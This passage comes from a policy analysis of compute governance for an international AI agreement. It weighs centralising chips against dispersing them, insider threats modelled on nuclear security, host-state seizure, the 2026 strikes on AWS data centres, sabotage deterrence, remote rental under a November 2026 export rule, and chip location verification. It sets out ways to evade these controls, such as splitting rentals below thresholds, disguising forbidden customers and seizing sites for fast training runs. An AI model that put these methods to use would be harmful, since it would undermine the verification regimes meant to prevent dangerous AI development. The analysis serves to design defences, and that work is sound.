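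A contractor with a pass to all five sites could in principle reach all one million chips. Regulators could require contractors to have local passes that expire after each job, an escort from the permanent staff, and the same background checks as employees. They could also ban unrelated tenants from buildings with monitored chips. Several American attempts to control access to data centres have lapsed. According to Shah and Feldman, these include a 2024 proposal to make cloud companies verify their customers and a January 2025 rule that would have kept model weights on separate servers from other companies' data.

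### What happened when countries gathered nuclear material

Governments have more experience of concentrating nuclear material than of concentrating chips. *Consolidation* (Bunn and Harrell, 2012) reported that hundreds of buildings across some 32 countries held highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. By then, 20 countries had given up all such material on their soil. About 180 research reactors that once used highly enriched uranium had closed or switched to a fuel that can't be used in a bomb.

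Bunn and Harrell's first argument for keeping nuclear material at fewer sites is about insiders. Each site gives another group of people access to the material and adds another chance that security will be weak. Guards can reduce the risk of theft from a building, but only removing the material can eliminate it. Fewer sites also let a country buy better security for less money. Bunn and Harrell conclude that the programme to remove material from sites has made the world safer. This is plausible, but they count the sites and countries cleared, not the thefts prevented.

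The nuclear approach would start with places that have enough material for a bomb, weak security and a serious local threat. Research reactors often fit that description because their stocks are small and their protection is modest. Scher and colleagues' timetable for chips instead starts with the largest clusters, because its main aim is to stop forbidden training. The nuclear order suits theft prevention, since thieves look for the easiest target.

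Bunn and Harrell also suggest requiring every site with dangerous material to meet strict security rules, because the expense would encourage owners to give up material they didn't need. Chip regulators could likewise require guards, cameras and vetted staff wherever monitored chips are kept, and let small owners decide whether moving their chips would be cheaper. Bunn and Harrell also propose that the United States buy highly enriched uranium from any willing country for around $25,000 a kilogram, much as Scher and colleagues suggest buying chips.

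### More guards, and the break-in at Y-12

The political scientist Scott Sagan warned after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that hiring more guards could make nuclear sites less secure. His warning is relevant to centralisation because concentrating material is supposed to pay for stronger guard forces. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) gives three reasons: each new guard might be a traitor who can disable the whole system, guards may become less alert because they expect colleagues to respond, and managers who feel safer may take greater risks.

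Bunn's reply shows that whether adding guards helps depends heavily on how strong these effects are. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers everyone's individual chance by 15 percentage points. If guards act independently, two guards do best, with an 84% chance between them, and six have no chance of stopping the attack. Bunn instead assumes that each additional guard lowers everyone's individual chance by 15% of its current level. Five guards then do best, with a chance of about 92%, and larger forces do only gradually worse. If the reduction is 5%, the overall chance soon approaches 100% as guards are added.

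Bunn found no public data to show which version is closest to reality. A computer simulation in Ghaffarzadegan (2008), *How a System Backfires*, supports Sagan's warnings about traitors and inattention. In an earlier version of the paper, Ghaffarzadegan explains that the simulation keeps the organisation's ability to supervise guards constant as the number of guards grows. That assumption makes failure much more likely, so the result is best read as a warning against hiring people faster than an organisation can vet and supervise them. A programme that had to staff five huge chip sites within months would face this danger.

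The conduct of staff at a consolidated nuclear site let outsiders reach the wall of its uranium store in 2012. The Y-12 complex in Tennessee held almost all of the United States' highly enriched uranium, according to POGO's *Time to Downsize America's Bloated Nuclear Weapons Complex*, and planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. On 28 July, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences around the store and defaced its outer wall.

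The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found failures at nearly every stage. A camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. Another camera showed the protesters cutting a fence, but the officer operating it didn't notice them. A second officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance workers. The first officer to arrive noticed the protesters only when they walked up to his vehicle to surrender.

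Frequent false alarms had made the guards less attentive. Bunn and Sagan report that a new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one. Guo and Tomlinson observe that hardware at large AI sites fails daily and sometimes hourly, so these sites could have a similar problem. If the monitoring system raised an alarm whenever a server stopped responding, staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. A site with 200,000 chips would need a way to tell ordinary faults from interference before it could benefit from more alarms.

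Y-12 also shows a drawback of separating responsibilities. One contractor maintained the cameras and alarms while another supplied the guards, and the inspector general thought this had led to conflicting priorities. The government later put both under the same contractor. Chip sites could still have separate monitoring staff, but those staff would need control over repairs to their cameras. If they had to wait for the operator's technicians, the operator could weaken the monitoring by leaving equipment broken.

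Federal managers had rated the site's security highly in official reports, relying partly on the contractors' self-assessments. Earlier tests had also been unreliable. In 2004, the inspector general found that guard-force managers had told officers in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. When the government tested the guards' knowledge after the 2012 break-in, the questions and answers were compromised, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012).

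These failures undermine the assumption that a valuable, expensive site will automatically have alert guards. A regulator would need to run surprise tests, using people whose pay doesn't depend on the site's managers. The failures don't prove that the uranium would have been safer spread across many sites. Smaller sites might have had even worse security, and POGO, a watchdog group, cites the break-in in arguing for further consolidation.

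### How chips differ from uranium

The case for consolidating sites is stronger for nuclear weapons than for chips, because the theft of one bomb would be a catastrophe. Bunn and Harrell argue that a store with ten nuclear weapons poses nearly the same risk of theft as one with 1,000, so having fewer stores matters more than the amount in each. With chips, the amount matters a great deal, because it determines how quickly the chips could complete a forbidden training run. Reducing the number of sites is therefore less clearly beneficial for chips if it lets one insider compromise far more of them.

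Chips are easier to count than nuclear material. Bunn and Harrell warn that insiders may be able to take uranium or plutonium powder without anyone noticing, and thieves have taken such material from sites that didn't know it was missing. Inspectors can identify chips one by one, which makes secret theft from a large site harder unless insiders have altered the register or the test.

Bunn and Sagan found that insiders had carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Chip smugglers have more often bought chips through front companies, sometimes allegedly with help from staff at server makers. Ordinary companies can lawfully order chips but not bomb-grade uranium, so judging from nuclear thefts would probably overstate the share of chip smuggling that better control of site staff would prevent under present sales rules.

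Uranium can stay in a sealed vault for years, but AI chips need power, cooling, repairs and usually a network connection to be useful, so technicians have to keep entering the building and administrators have to keep logging in. A disloyal employee at a uranium store must get the material out before anyone can build a bomb with it. At a data centre, an employee with the right password could let someone run forbidden work on the chips without removing them.

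## Governments as threats: seizure by the host state and attack from outside

Vetting, two-person rules and compartmentalised access depend on the site's operator wanting staff to obey the rules. That condition fails if the host state decides to break an agreement, because the guards, technicians and courts all answer to it. Centralisation makes it harder for a government to cheat in secret, but it also leaves a large working cluster that the government could seize openly.

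### Why domestic security doesn't reassure other countries

Governments use security clearances to check that employees are loyal to them. This does not reassure foreign countries, because a loyal technician is the most likely to obey an official order to switch off a camera. Two-person rules also add little protection, because the government can give everyone on the shift the same order.

Scher and Thiergart designed their checks against a cheating government that has physical access to the chips. They suggest reading their study as an answer to how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance. Such a government might spend billions of dollars on a forbidden AI project and billions more on defeating the checks, so they want checks that make cheating vastly more expensive, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long.

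A host government can also gain from a site without breaking any agreement. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, warns that local law may let a government compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate. Data centres are expensive to relocate, so a host could use them as leverage in an unrelated dispute. The paper sets out a research programme and does not estimate how likely any of this is.

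### Foreign inspectors and shared control

Other countries can trust a site only if some of the people there don't answer to the host. Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and Thiergart consider requiring inspectors who read an operator's code to live on site, with limited contact with their home country, so that they can't pass on secrets. But those limits could also stop them from reporting that soldiers have arrived, so they would need a separate alarm, such as a daily signal whose absence counts as a warning.

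Inspectors could also check a data centre's plans against the building, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear facilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends this practice, which could reveal hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Cameras and exit checks would then make it hard for the host to remove chips secretly. None of these measures would stop a government from sending in troops, but they would force it to break the agreement openly.

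Joint operation would give foreign staff some control over the site. Two countries could each supply half of every shift, and opening a server or changing a camera's settings could require one person from each. A secret order from the host government would then fail unless that government could also bribe or coerce the foreign staff. But foreign engineers would learn a great deal about the host's most valuable technology, so governments might refuse.

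Governments have been slow to accept even ordinary inspections. The IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. The paper therefore treats international inspection of data centres as a long-term goal, limited to the largest clusters. Given that record, the 120 days that Article V allows for gathering chips in monitored sites looks very optimistic.

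### Neutral countries and military bases

Scher and Thiergart also discuss a data centre that all parties trust, perhaps built in a neutral country. Verifiers would use it only to rerun a sample of each country's declared workloads. Even this could take years to set up, because every party would have to be confident that no company in the supply chain had planted a weakness in the chips.

Moving all large clusters to neutral countries would be a much bigger step and would replace one host state with another. A neutral government could use its own police and courts to seize the clusters, and a stronger country could threaten or invade it. The move would help only if the new host had less to gain from a forbidden project, or lacked the engineers to run one.

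Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities because this could make verification much harder. These facilities contain other secrets, so the host government would have a plausible excuse for keeping foreign inspectors out.

The choice also affects a site's legal status in war. A data centre that a military owns or operates is a lawful target, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, while the law protects one that does only civilian work. Many commercial data centres serve both military and civilian customers, and an attacker usually can't tell how much of the work is military. A base might offer better air defences, but the chips there would lose the legal protection given to civilian sites.

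### Fewer governments to persuade

Scher and Thiergart favour fewer countries and fewer sites because an agreement then depends on fewer governments and there are fewer buildings to monitor. This matters more for foreign inspectors than for domestic ones, since each host government has to grant visas and rights of entry and can withdraw them. If ten countries had ten sites each, inspectors would need permission from ten governments and monitoring equipment for 100 sites. With two countries and five sites in each, they would need permission from two governments and equipment for ten sites.

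However, each remaining country would hold more of the chips. If a million chips were divided equally, a country that broke the agreement would have 100,000 if ten countries held chips and 500,000 if only two did. Keeping chips out of other countries could also backfire. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that tighter export controls might reduce American influence and encourage China to expand its own chip production. With new producers, an agreement would have to include more governments.

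The MIRI Technical Governance Team recognises that a member leaving the agreement would be especially dangerous because members would hold most of the world's AI chips. Its draft would therefore require a departing country to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its clusters. A government that intended to race ahead would have little reason to comply. The team cites North Korea as an example of how the world can respond to such a country. North Korea suffered severe sanctions after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, but it did not give them up.

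### How quickly a state could use a seized site

A government that expels inspectors from a large data centre keeps a cluster with power, cooling and networking already in place. The danger depends on how quickly that cluster could complete a forbidden training run. If training uses half of a chip's 8-bit capacity, as MIRI assumes, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^20 operations a second and reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations in about 2.8 hours.

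The table compares that cluster with others. Its last column is based on 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly the size of the largest known training runs in late 2025.

| Linked H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 2,000 | 6 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 58 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 6 days |

These times assume that the government has its code, data and engineers ready, and that the chips work as efficiently in a very large cluster as in a small one. Both assumptions favour the government. But it could make many of its preparations in secret before expelling anyone.

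If the same 100,000 chips were spread over 50 sites, the government would first have to move 12,500 eight-chip servers into a building with at least 70 megawatts of power to get one large cluster. It could easily enter all 50 sites, since they are on its own territory, so the delay would come from transporting and connecting the servers. It might avoid moving them by training across the sites over the internet, at some loss of efficiency.

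Dispersal on this scale would do little to protect the draft's limit of 10^24 operations, because each site's 2,000 chips could reach it in six days on their own. Dispersal would protect much better against the largest runs, which would take one site eight years.

Which column matters more depends on how dangerous a run just above the limit would be. Developers have already released models trained with more computation than the limit allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, which the cluster of 100,000 chips could perform in about 11 hours. Repeating that run would break the agreement but would not by itself advance the state of the art. A government seeking a lead over its rivals would probably need the larger run or a more efficient training method.

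Restricting the data that flows between groups of chips could slow a government that seized a site. Scher and Thiergart use groups of 128 chips as an example. A government that seized 100,000 chips grouped this way would get about 780 small clusters, and each would need about 90 days to reach 10^24 operations. The government could rewire the site, but it would need a great deal of networking equipment, and inspectors could make sure that none was stored there.

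### Whether other countries could respond in time

Supporters of centralisation can reply that other governments would know within hours if the host state expelled their inspectors, whereas a hidden cluster might operate for years. They would also know exactly where the chips were. Disabling five sites is easier than disabling 500, particularly if an attacker can do it by cutting off their power.

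Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that methods for detecting secret violations can't prevent open ones. They rely on enforcement for open violations, which would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project through cyberattacks or by seizing or disabling hardware.

Under the draft, members could demand an inspection within 24 hours, but 100,000 chips could perform more than eight times the banned amount of computation in that time. Sanctions usually take months to have much effect. Outsiders could prevent a quick breach of the 10^24 limit only if they could stop the chips almost immediately, for example with an off-switch controlled by several countries.

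The reply is much more convincing for the largest runs. With 100,000 chips, a government would need about two months for such a run, which would give others time to negotiate, threaten and prepare an attack. With a million chips at one site, others would have less than a week. Stargate Abilene already has about that capacity. This is a reason to limit the size of each site as well as the number of sites, although a government could still try to link several sites together.

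Better training methods would shorten the warning time. If the computation needed kept falling by a factor of three each year, the 58-day run would take about six days after two years.

Scher and colleagues also concede that any plan that leaves chips intact may allow too little time to stop a country that breaks the agreement. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder plan to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough. However, this depends on how governments would behave in a crisis, which inspections cannot guarantee.

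### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Large data centres can also attract attacks from abroad. On 1 March 2026, during a US and Israeli military campaign against Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, an industry body, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

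AWS reported structural damage and disrupted power. Fire-suppression systems then caused water damage in some places. The outages affected banks, payment services, delivery apps and business software, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn also quotes an analyst who points out that an attacker can take a data centre offline without hitting the servers, by destroying some of its cooling equipment, which usually stands outside.

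Guards and fences offered no protection against drones. AWS's main defence was redundancy. It divides each region into at least three physically separate zones within 100 km of one another (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*), so that if one building fails, others can take over its work. This suits fires and local power cuts, but the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. The usual redundancy failed because several sites were damaged at once, according to Christian (2026) in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

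AWS was still recovering more than six months later. On 3 March it said work at the UAE sites was progressing. In April, a disruption to a second zone in Bahrain took that whole region offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site, and that Iranian state media said the site had been "destroyed".

On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in the Bahrain region or in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

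*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. RUSI, a British defence think tank, doubts that Iran knew whether these buildings were used for military work. It thinks Iran may have wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, disrupt daily life and warn countries that support American forces. An Iranian news agency also published a list of "legitimate targets" that included Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia.

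These were ordinary cloud data centres, and AWS's announcements concern data and services, so the attack isn't direct evidence about losses of AI chips. But it suggests two requirements for centralisation. Large sites need to be far enough apart that one campaign can't reach them all, and 100 km wasn't enough here. They also need spare capacity elsewhere. AWS's customers could move because the company had working computers in other regions. If a country had gathered its AI chips into two or three sites with no spare capacity, users of a damaged site might have no other computers to use.

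An attack that destroys chips doesn't supply them to a forbidden user, but the confusion afterwards could help smugglers. Inspectors might have to leave, and an operator could claim that missing chips were in the rubble. A regulator would need to secure the ruins and identify the chips' remains before removing any chips from its register.

### Vulnerability as a deterrent

Some strategists want large AI sites to remain open to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it gave the rival overwhelming power, so each government has reason not to attempt such a project. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

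*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how states could escalate against a rival's AI projects, from spying to secret sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres or power plants. Physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, according to the paper, but the threat of them is credible partly because data centres above ground can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles.

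A government could try to avoid attack by building underground. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and rivals could sabotage the project during construction. They also recommend formal understandings against fortifying large sites, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that neither would feel safe enough to strike first. They would place large data centres far from cities to protect civilians.

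Centralisation suits this strategy because it puts the chips in a few visible places. An attacker able to disable ten sites could disable all the chips if they were in five large sites, but only 2% of them if they were spread equally over 500.

Centralisation is supposed to improve security, but deterrence by sabotage needs that security to have gaps. Barnett and Scher point out that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep their technology from terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage. One of the methods in *Superintelligence Strategy* is to recruit or blackmail insiders. A site that eliminated insider threats would be harder to sabotage quietly, which could leave rivals with more violent options.

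If hospitals and universities moved their chips into a secured site, an attack on it would harm them too. A rival might therefore hesitate to attack, and a government planning a forbidden project could exploit that hesitation. *Superintelligence Strategy* favours inspections that would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, but inspections wouldn't protect a hospital's chips if the site were attacked.

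*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that deterrence works only if governments already believe in the threat, and some leader may not. It also predicts that deterrence will be temporary, because better hardware and training methods will change what rivals have to watch and attack. The paper doesn't reject deterrence entirely, since an unrestrained race could also lead to war and it might buy time for safety research. Barnett and Scher add that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China, and that past sabotage has usually happened in wartime.

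Iran's attack on AWS supports only part of the case for deterrence. It showed that cheap drones can disable large data centres for months. But Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop an AI project, so the attack is weak evidence about whether fear of sabotage would persuade a government to abandon one.

### Spreading chips out or building at home

Others see the same vulnerability as a reason to spread computing over more places. RUSI notes that AWS told customers to move their work outside the conflict area, which a provider with data centres in only one country could not have offered. Ukraine kept expanding its digital public services during Russian attacks, and RUSI treats that experience as further evidence for holding systems abroad. Spreading sites out gives less protection if an enemy targets a company because of its nationality, since the company's sites elsewhere may also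 be at risk.

AI chips could be dispersed across twenty sites in different regions without returning to hundreds of small server rooms. Twenty sites would be harder to destroy in one campaign than five, and foreign inspectors could still watch all of them permanently. If a million chips were split evenly among twenty sites, a government that seized one site would have 50,000 chips and need about 116 days to match the largest training runs of 2025. With five sites, it would have 200,000 chips and need about 29 days. However, twenty sites would mean more buildings to guard and monitor.

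Governments could also try to defend the sites they have. A former US security official quoted by Kahn suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defences, and Tom's Hardware reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres. Brookings doubts that such measures would reliably stop repeated attacks by large numbers of cheap drones, especially if the drones hit the power supply. It adds that a host state can't guarantee a site's physical safety by signing an agreement.

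That makes building at home more attractive to the United States, which would then control the territory as well as the companies. The Gulf's largest project has stalled. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt complex in the UAE, but it had not signed a lease by September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. But Brookings warns that American sites face long waits for power, equipment shortages and growing local opposition, including county bans on new data centres. It concludes that governments should decide which kinds of work can safely go to which countries.

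Building at home protects a country from foreign hosts but doesn't reassure the other parties to an agreement. If the United States and China each kept all their chips on their own soil, each would have to worry about the other as a host state.

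## Remote use by forbidden customers

A customer on another continent can use an AI chip without moving it, by opening an account with a cloud company, uploading code and data, running a program on the rented chips and downloading the result. The data centre would still pass every check of its hardware, because the serial numbers would match the register and location verification would place each chip in the right building. If the rules bar the customer from using those chips, this is diversion, even though no chip has been smuggled.

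Guards can't prevent remote use, since only data leaves the building. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, and a 10-gigabit connection could send it in about 13 minutes. The customer needs the chips only until training ends. At the speeds assumed earlier, renting 100,000 H100s for 58 days would match the largest training runs of late 2025.

### Would smugglers' customers rent instead?

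Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that US export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and confirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy restricted chips, but could rent the same chips from a Malaysian cloud company without one.

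Stricter control of deliveries would make smuggled chips scarcer and more expensive, so some buyers would presumably rent instead. If a crackdown kept 100,000 H100s out of China but the intended buyers rented 60,000 elsewhere, they would lose the use of only 40,000. Renting wouldn't suit everyone, since a military laboratory, for example, might not want a foreign company to handle its data.

There is little evidence of how many buyers would switch from smuggled chips to rented computing power. Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, rents computing power for training and prioritises providers outside China, according to a Reuters report cited in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). This shows that a leading developer depends on renting, but not that it ever used smuggled chips or stopped using them.

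If new rules make renting chips harder, Chinese companies may switch to smuggled ones and offer more for them. A rise in grey-market prices after November 2026 would be a sign of this, although growing demand for AI could raise prices too.

### Identifying the customer and its owners

Cloud companies can verify customers' identities before renting them chips, as banks do before opening accounts. A provider would check a customer's registration, address, directors and source of payment, and ask why it needed so many chips. Such checks catch careless customers more easily than determined ones, because a broker can register a genuine company in Singapore with a local director and bank account. The provider may also never deal with the final user, because a reseller can rent a block of chips and divide it among its own customers.

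The next step is to find out who owns the customer. US export rules take into account where a company and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, have their headquarters. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that its licence requirement for supplying advanced chips to Chinese companies also covers their subsidiaries in other countries, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). A cloud provider applying the same test might find that a Malaysian customer belongs to a holding company in Singapore, which belongs to a company in Shenzhen.

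A provider can't use ownership records to identify a customer that has no Chinese owner but rents chips on a Chinese company's behalf. Shareholders may also hold shares for someone else. The provider would have to look for other signs, such as a new company that has few employees but can pay for thousands of chips, or engineers who mostly log in from China.

### Measuring use and cutting off access

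Providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill by usage. A regulator could use these records to spot a job that occupied thousands of chips continuously for weeks, without reading the customer's code. Even confidential computing, which hides a customer's data from the operator, wouldn't hide the number of chips. But each provider's records cover only its own chips, so a customer could avoid notice by dividing its work among several providers, unless a regulator combined their records.

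If a provider discovers that a customer is ineligible, it can close the account within minutes. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim emphasised this advantage in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a 2023 paper from the research organisation GovAI. They argued that controls on rented computing can be more precise than controls on chip sales, because a regulator can limit how much computing a customer gets and suspend access at any time. A chip seller can do neither after delivery. They proposed that the US government require providers to verify customers above a computing threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases.

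The bureau's May 2026 guidance clarified who needed a licence to obtain chips, but genuine data centre operators that otherwise complied with the rules did not have to stop using the chips they already had, according to *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

Egan and Heim's argument is sound for a customer that needs continuing access, but suspending an account doesn't recover a model the customer has already downloaded. If a provider took two months to trace the owners of the customer renting 100,000 H100s, the 58-day training run would already be over. Providers therefore need to complete the checks on very large customers before the work starts.

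US policy moved slowly towards such checks, and the 2024 proposal to require them of cloud companies lapsed. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the October 2024 scheme for approving data centres allowed officials to ask operators for detailed information about their customers and required security assurances from the host country. The unenforced diffusion rule of January 2025 advised cloud companies, in some cases, to ask whether a customer intended to export the model it was training, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

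In January 2026, the government made licences for chip exports to China conditional on the recipient screening remote users and keeping out unauthorised ones (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters must also list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, when they apply. For several months, licensed data centres in China had to screen their remote users, while many data centres elsewhere could rent chips to Chinese companies without a licence.

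### The November 2026 rule

The United States closed much of that gap on 19 November 2026. The rule's purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls on shipping chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's official replacement for the term "artificial intelligence".)

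The rule regulates cloud computing only indirectly. It requires a licence to export advanced chips, or transfer them abroad, if the exporter or other party knows that they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts.

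The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 758 H100s, or fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks. Data centres count together if their operator has linked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system.

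A cluster of 758 H100s would need about 21 years to match the largest training runs of late 2025, so the threshold is low enough to stop a customer from getting that much computing from any one provider. It is much looser than the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft agreement, which the same cluster could reach in about 15 days.

The table applies the new control to some invented cases. Other export rules might still require a licence.

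| Case | Does the new control require a licence? |
|---|---|
| A supplier ships chips to a data centre in Japan, knowing that it will rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes, before shipment |
| The data centre already has the chips and then decides to rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary | Yes, because the use has changed |
| Two linked data centres each rent 500 H100s to the same Chinese company | Yes, because they count together |
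| Two unconnected data centres each rent 500 H100s to the same Chinese company | No |
| A data centre rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese online shop for product recommendations | No, because commercial recommender systems are exempt |

The rule comes closest to Egan and Heim's idea in the second case, because it lets officials act after the chips have arrived. The data centre's owner or operator may have to obtain a licence, even if it played no part in the original export. Operators must also investigate their customers, including whether companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control them.

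Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. If they continue without one, they may face restrictions on future exports. This threat is strongest against a growing company that needs new chips every year, and weaker against an operator that plans to use its present chips until they wear out.

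The Bureau of Industry and Security will review licence applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban. It also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. However, the rule applies to chips sent or transferred abroad, so it does not appear to restrict renting chips in the United States, where the largest sites are.

The exemption for recommender systems will be hard to police. An online shop might rent 2,000 chips for product recommendations and use them at night to train a language model. The number of chips billed would be the same, so the operator would need some way to check what the chips were being used for.

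Some details of the rule may change, as the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The bureau issued it as an interim final rule, which let the bureau skip the usual prior consultation, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important issues. It also thinks some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies could be challenged.

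### The early response in China

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but one of the people Reuters interviewed said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, as Faisal reports.

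These are forecasts made within days of the rule taking effect, when existing providers still had most of their 90 days left. Moonshot's also assumes a complete loss of overseas computing, while the rule allows licences and smaller rentals. American AI companies were also trying to stop Chinese developers from training models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the two crackdowns together, and their effects will be difficult to separate. Still, Moonshot's forecast suggests that chips rented abroad are important to the company's work and hard to replace.

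### A few large cloud companies or many small ones

Large cloud companies can screen their customers better than small providers can. They can employ people who read Chinese company records, and they can compare a customer's activity across many sites. Thorough checks needn't be too expensive for a small provider. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting out 758 H100s would bring in about $13 million a year, so a $50,000 investigation would cost less than 0.4% of the first year's revenue. But a small provider may have nobody who can judge the results.

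Small providers also have more reason to ignore signs that a customer is forbidden. If a company rents out all of its 2,000 H100s, a customer using 758 of them provides 38% of its revenue. The same customer would provide less than 0.1% of the revenue of a company renting out a million H100s, and a ban on buying new chips could ruin that company's plans. But a much bigger customer could tempt even a large company to accept a weak explanation. Someone renting 100,000 H100s would pay about $1.75 billion a year at the same price.

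Having few operators helps most with supervision. A regulator can audit five companies far more closely than 500, and a customer has fewer ways to split a large job into rentals below the threshold. Suppose each provider's sites count as linked and a Chinese company rents just under 758 H100s from every provider. With five providers it could get about 3,800 H100s, which would need more than four years to match the largest training runs of late 2025. With 500 providers it could get about 379,000 and finish in 15 days, if the chips worked as efficiently as one cluster. In practice they would be much slower, and 500 contracts would be hard to keep secret, but the customer would have enough chips to make up for a large loss of efficiency.

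This benefit depends on the number of operators, so moving the chips into five buildings wouldn't provide it if 500 cloud companies still rented them out. The November rule could also discourage operators from linking their sites. Morrison Foerster suggests companies consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

### When the operator is dishonest

All these controls fail if the operator wants to serve a forbidden customer, because the operator keeps the account records, writes the bills and decides whom to disconnect. One dishonest operator would control 20% of the chips if there were five operators of equal size, and 0.2% if there were 500.

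An operator could hide a forbidden customer by inventing a different one or by recording the rented chips as idle. Inspectors could check whether a customer is real by contacting them and comparing the operator's bills with bank payments. Electricity records would help reveal chips falsely recorded as idle, since busy chips draw much more power than idle ones.

Inspectors would find it harder to disprove a claim that the chips were running the operator's own research. That work would have no outside customer to interview and no payment to trace, and it would use as much electricity as a forbidden training run. Inspectors would have to examine the work itself, for example by rerunning part of it as Scher and Thiergart propose, and compare the results with the operator's records.

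## Monitoring chips where they stand

The main alternative to centralisation is to leave chips where they are and check them remotely. The simplest version estimates each chip's location. More ambitious versions add hardware that could also record or restrict what a chip computes.

### How location verification works

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. A check has four steps:

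1. A trusted server in a known place, or "landmark", sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, which shows that the reply came from that chip.
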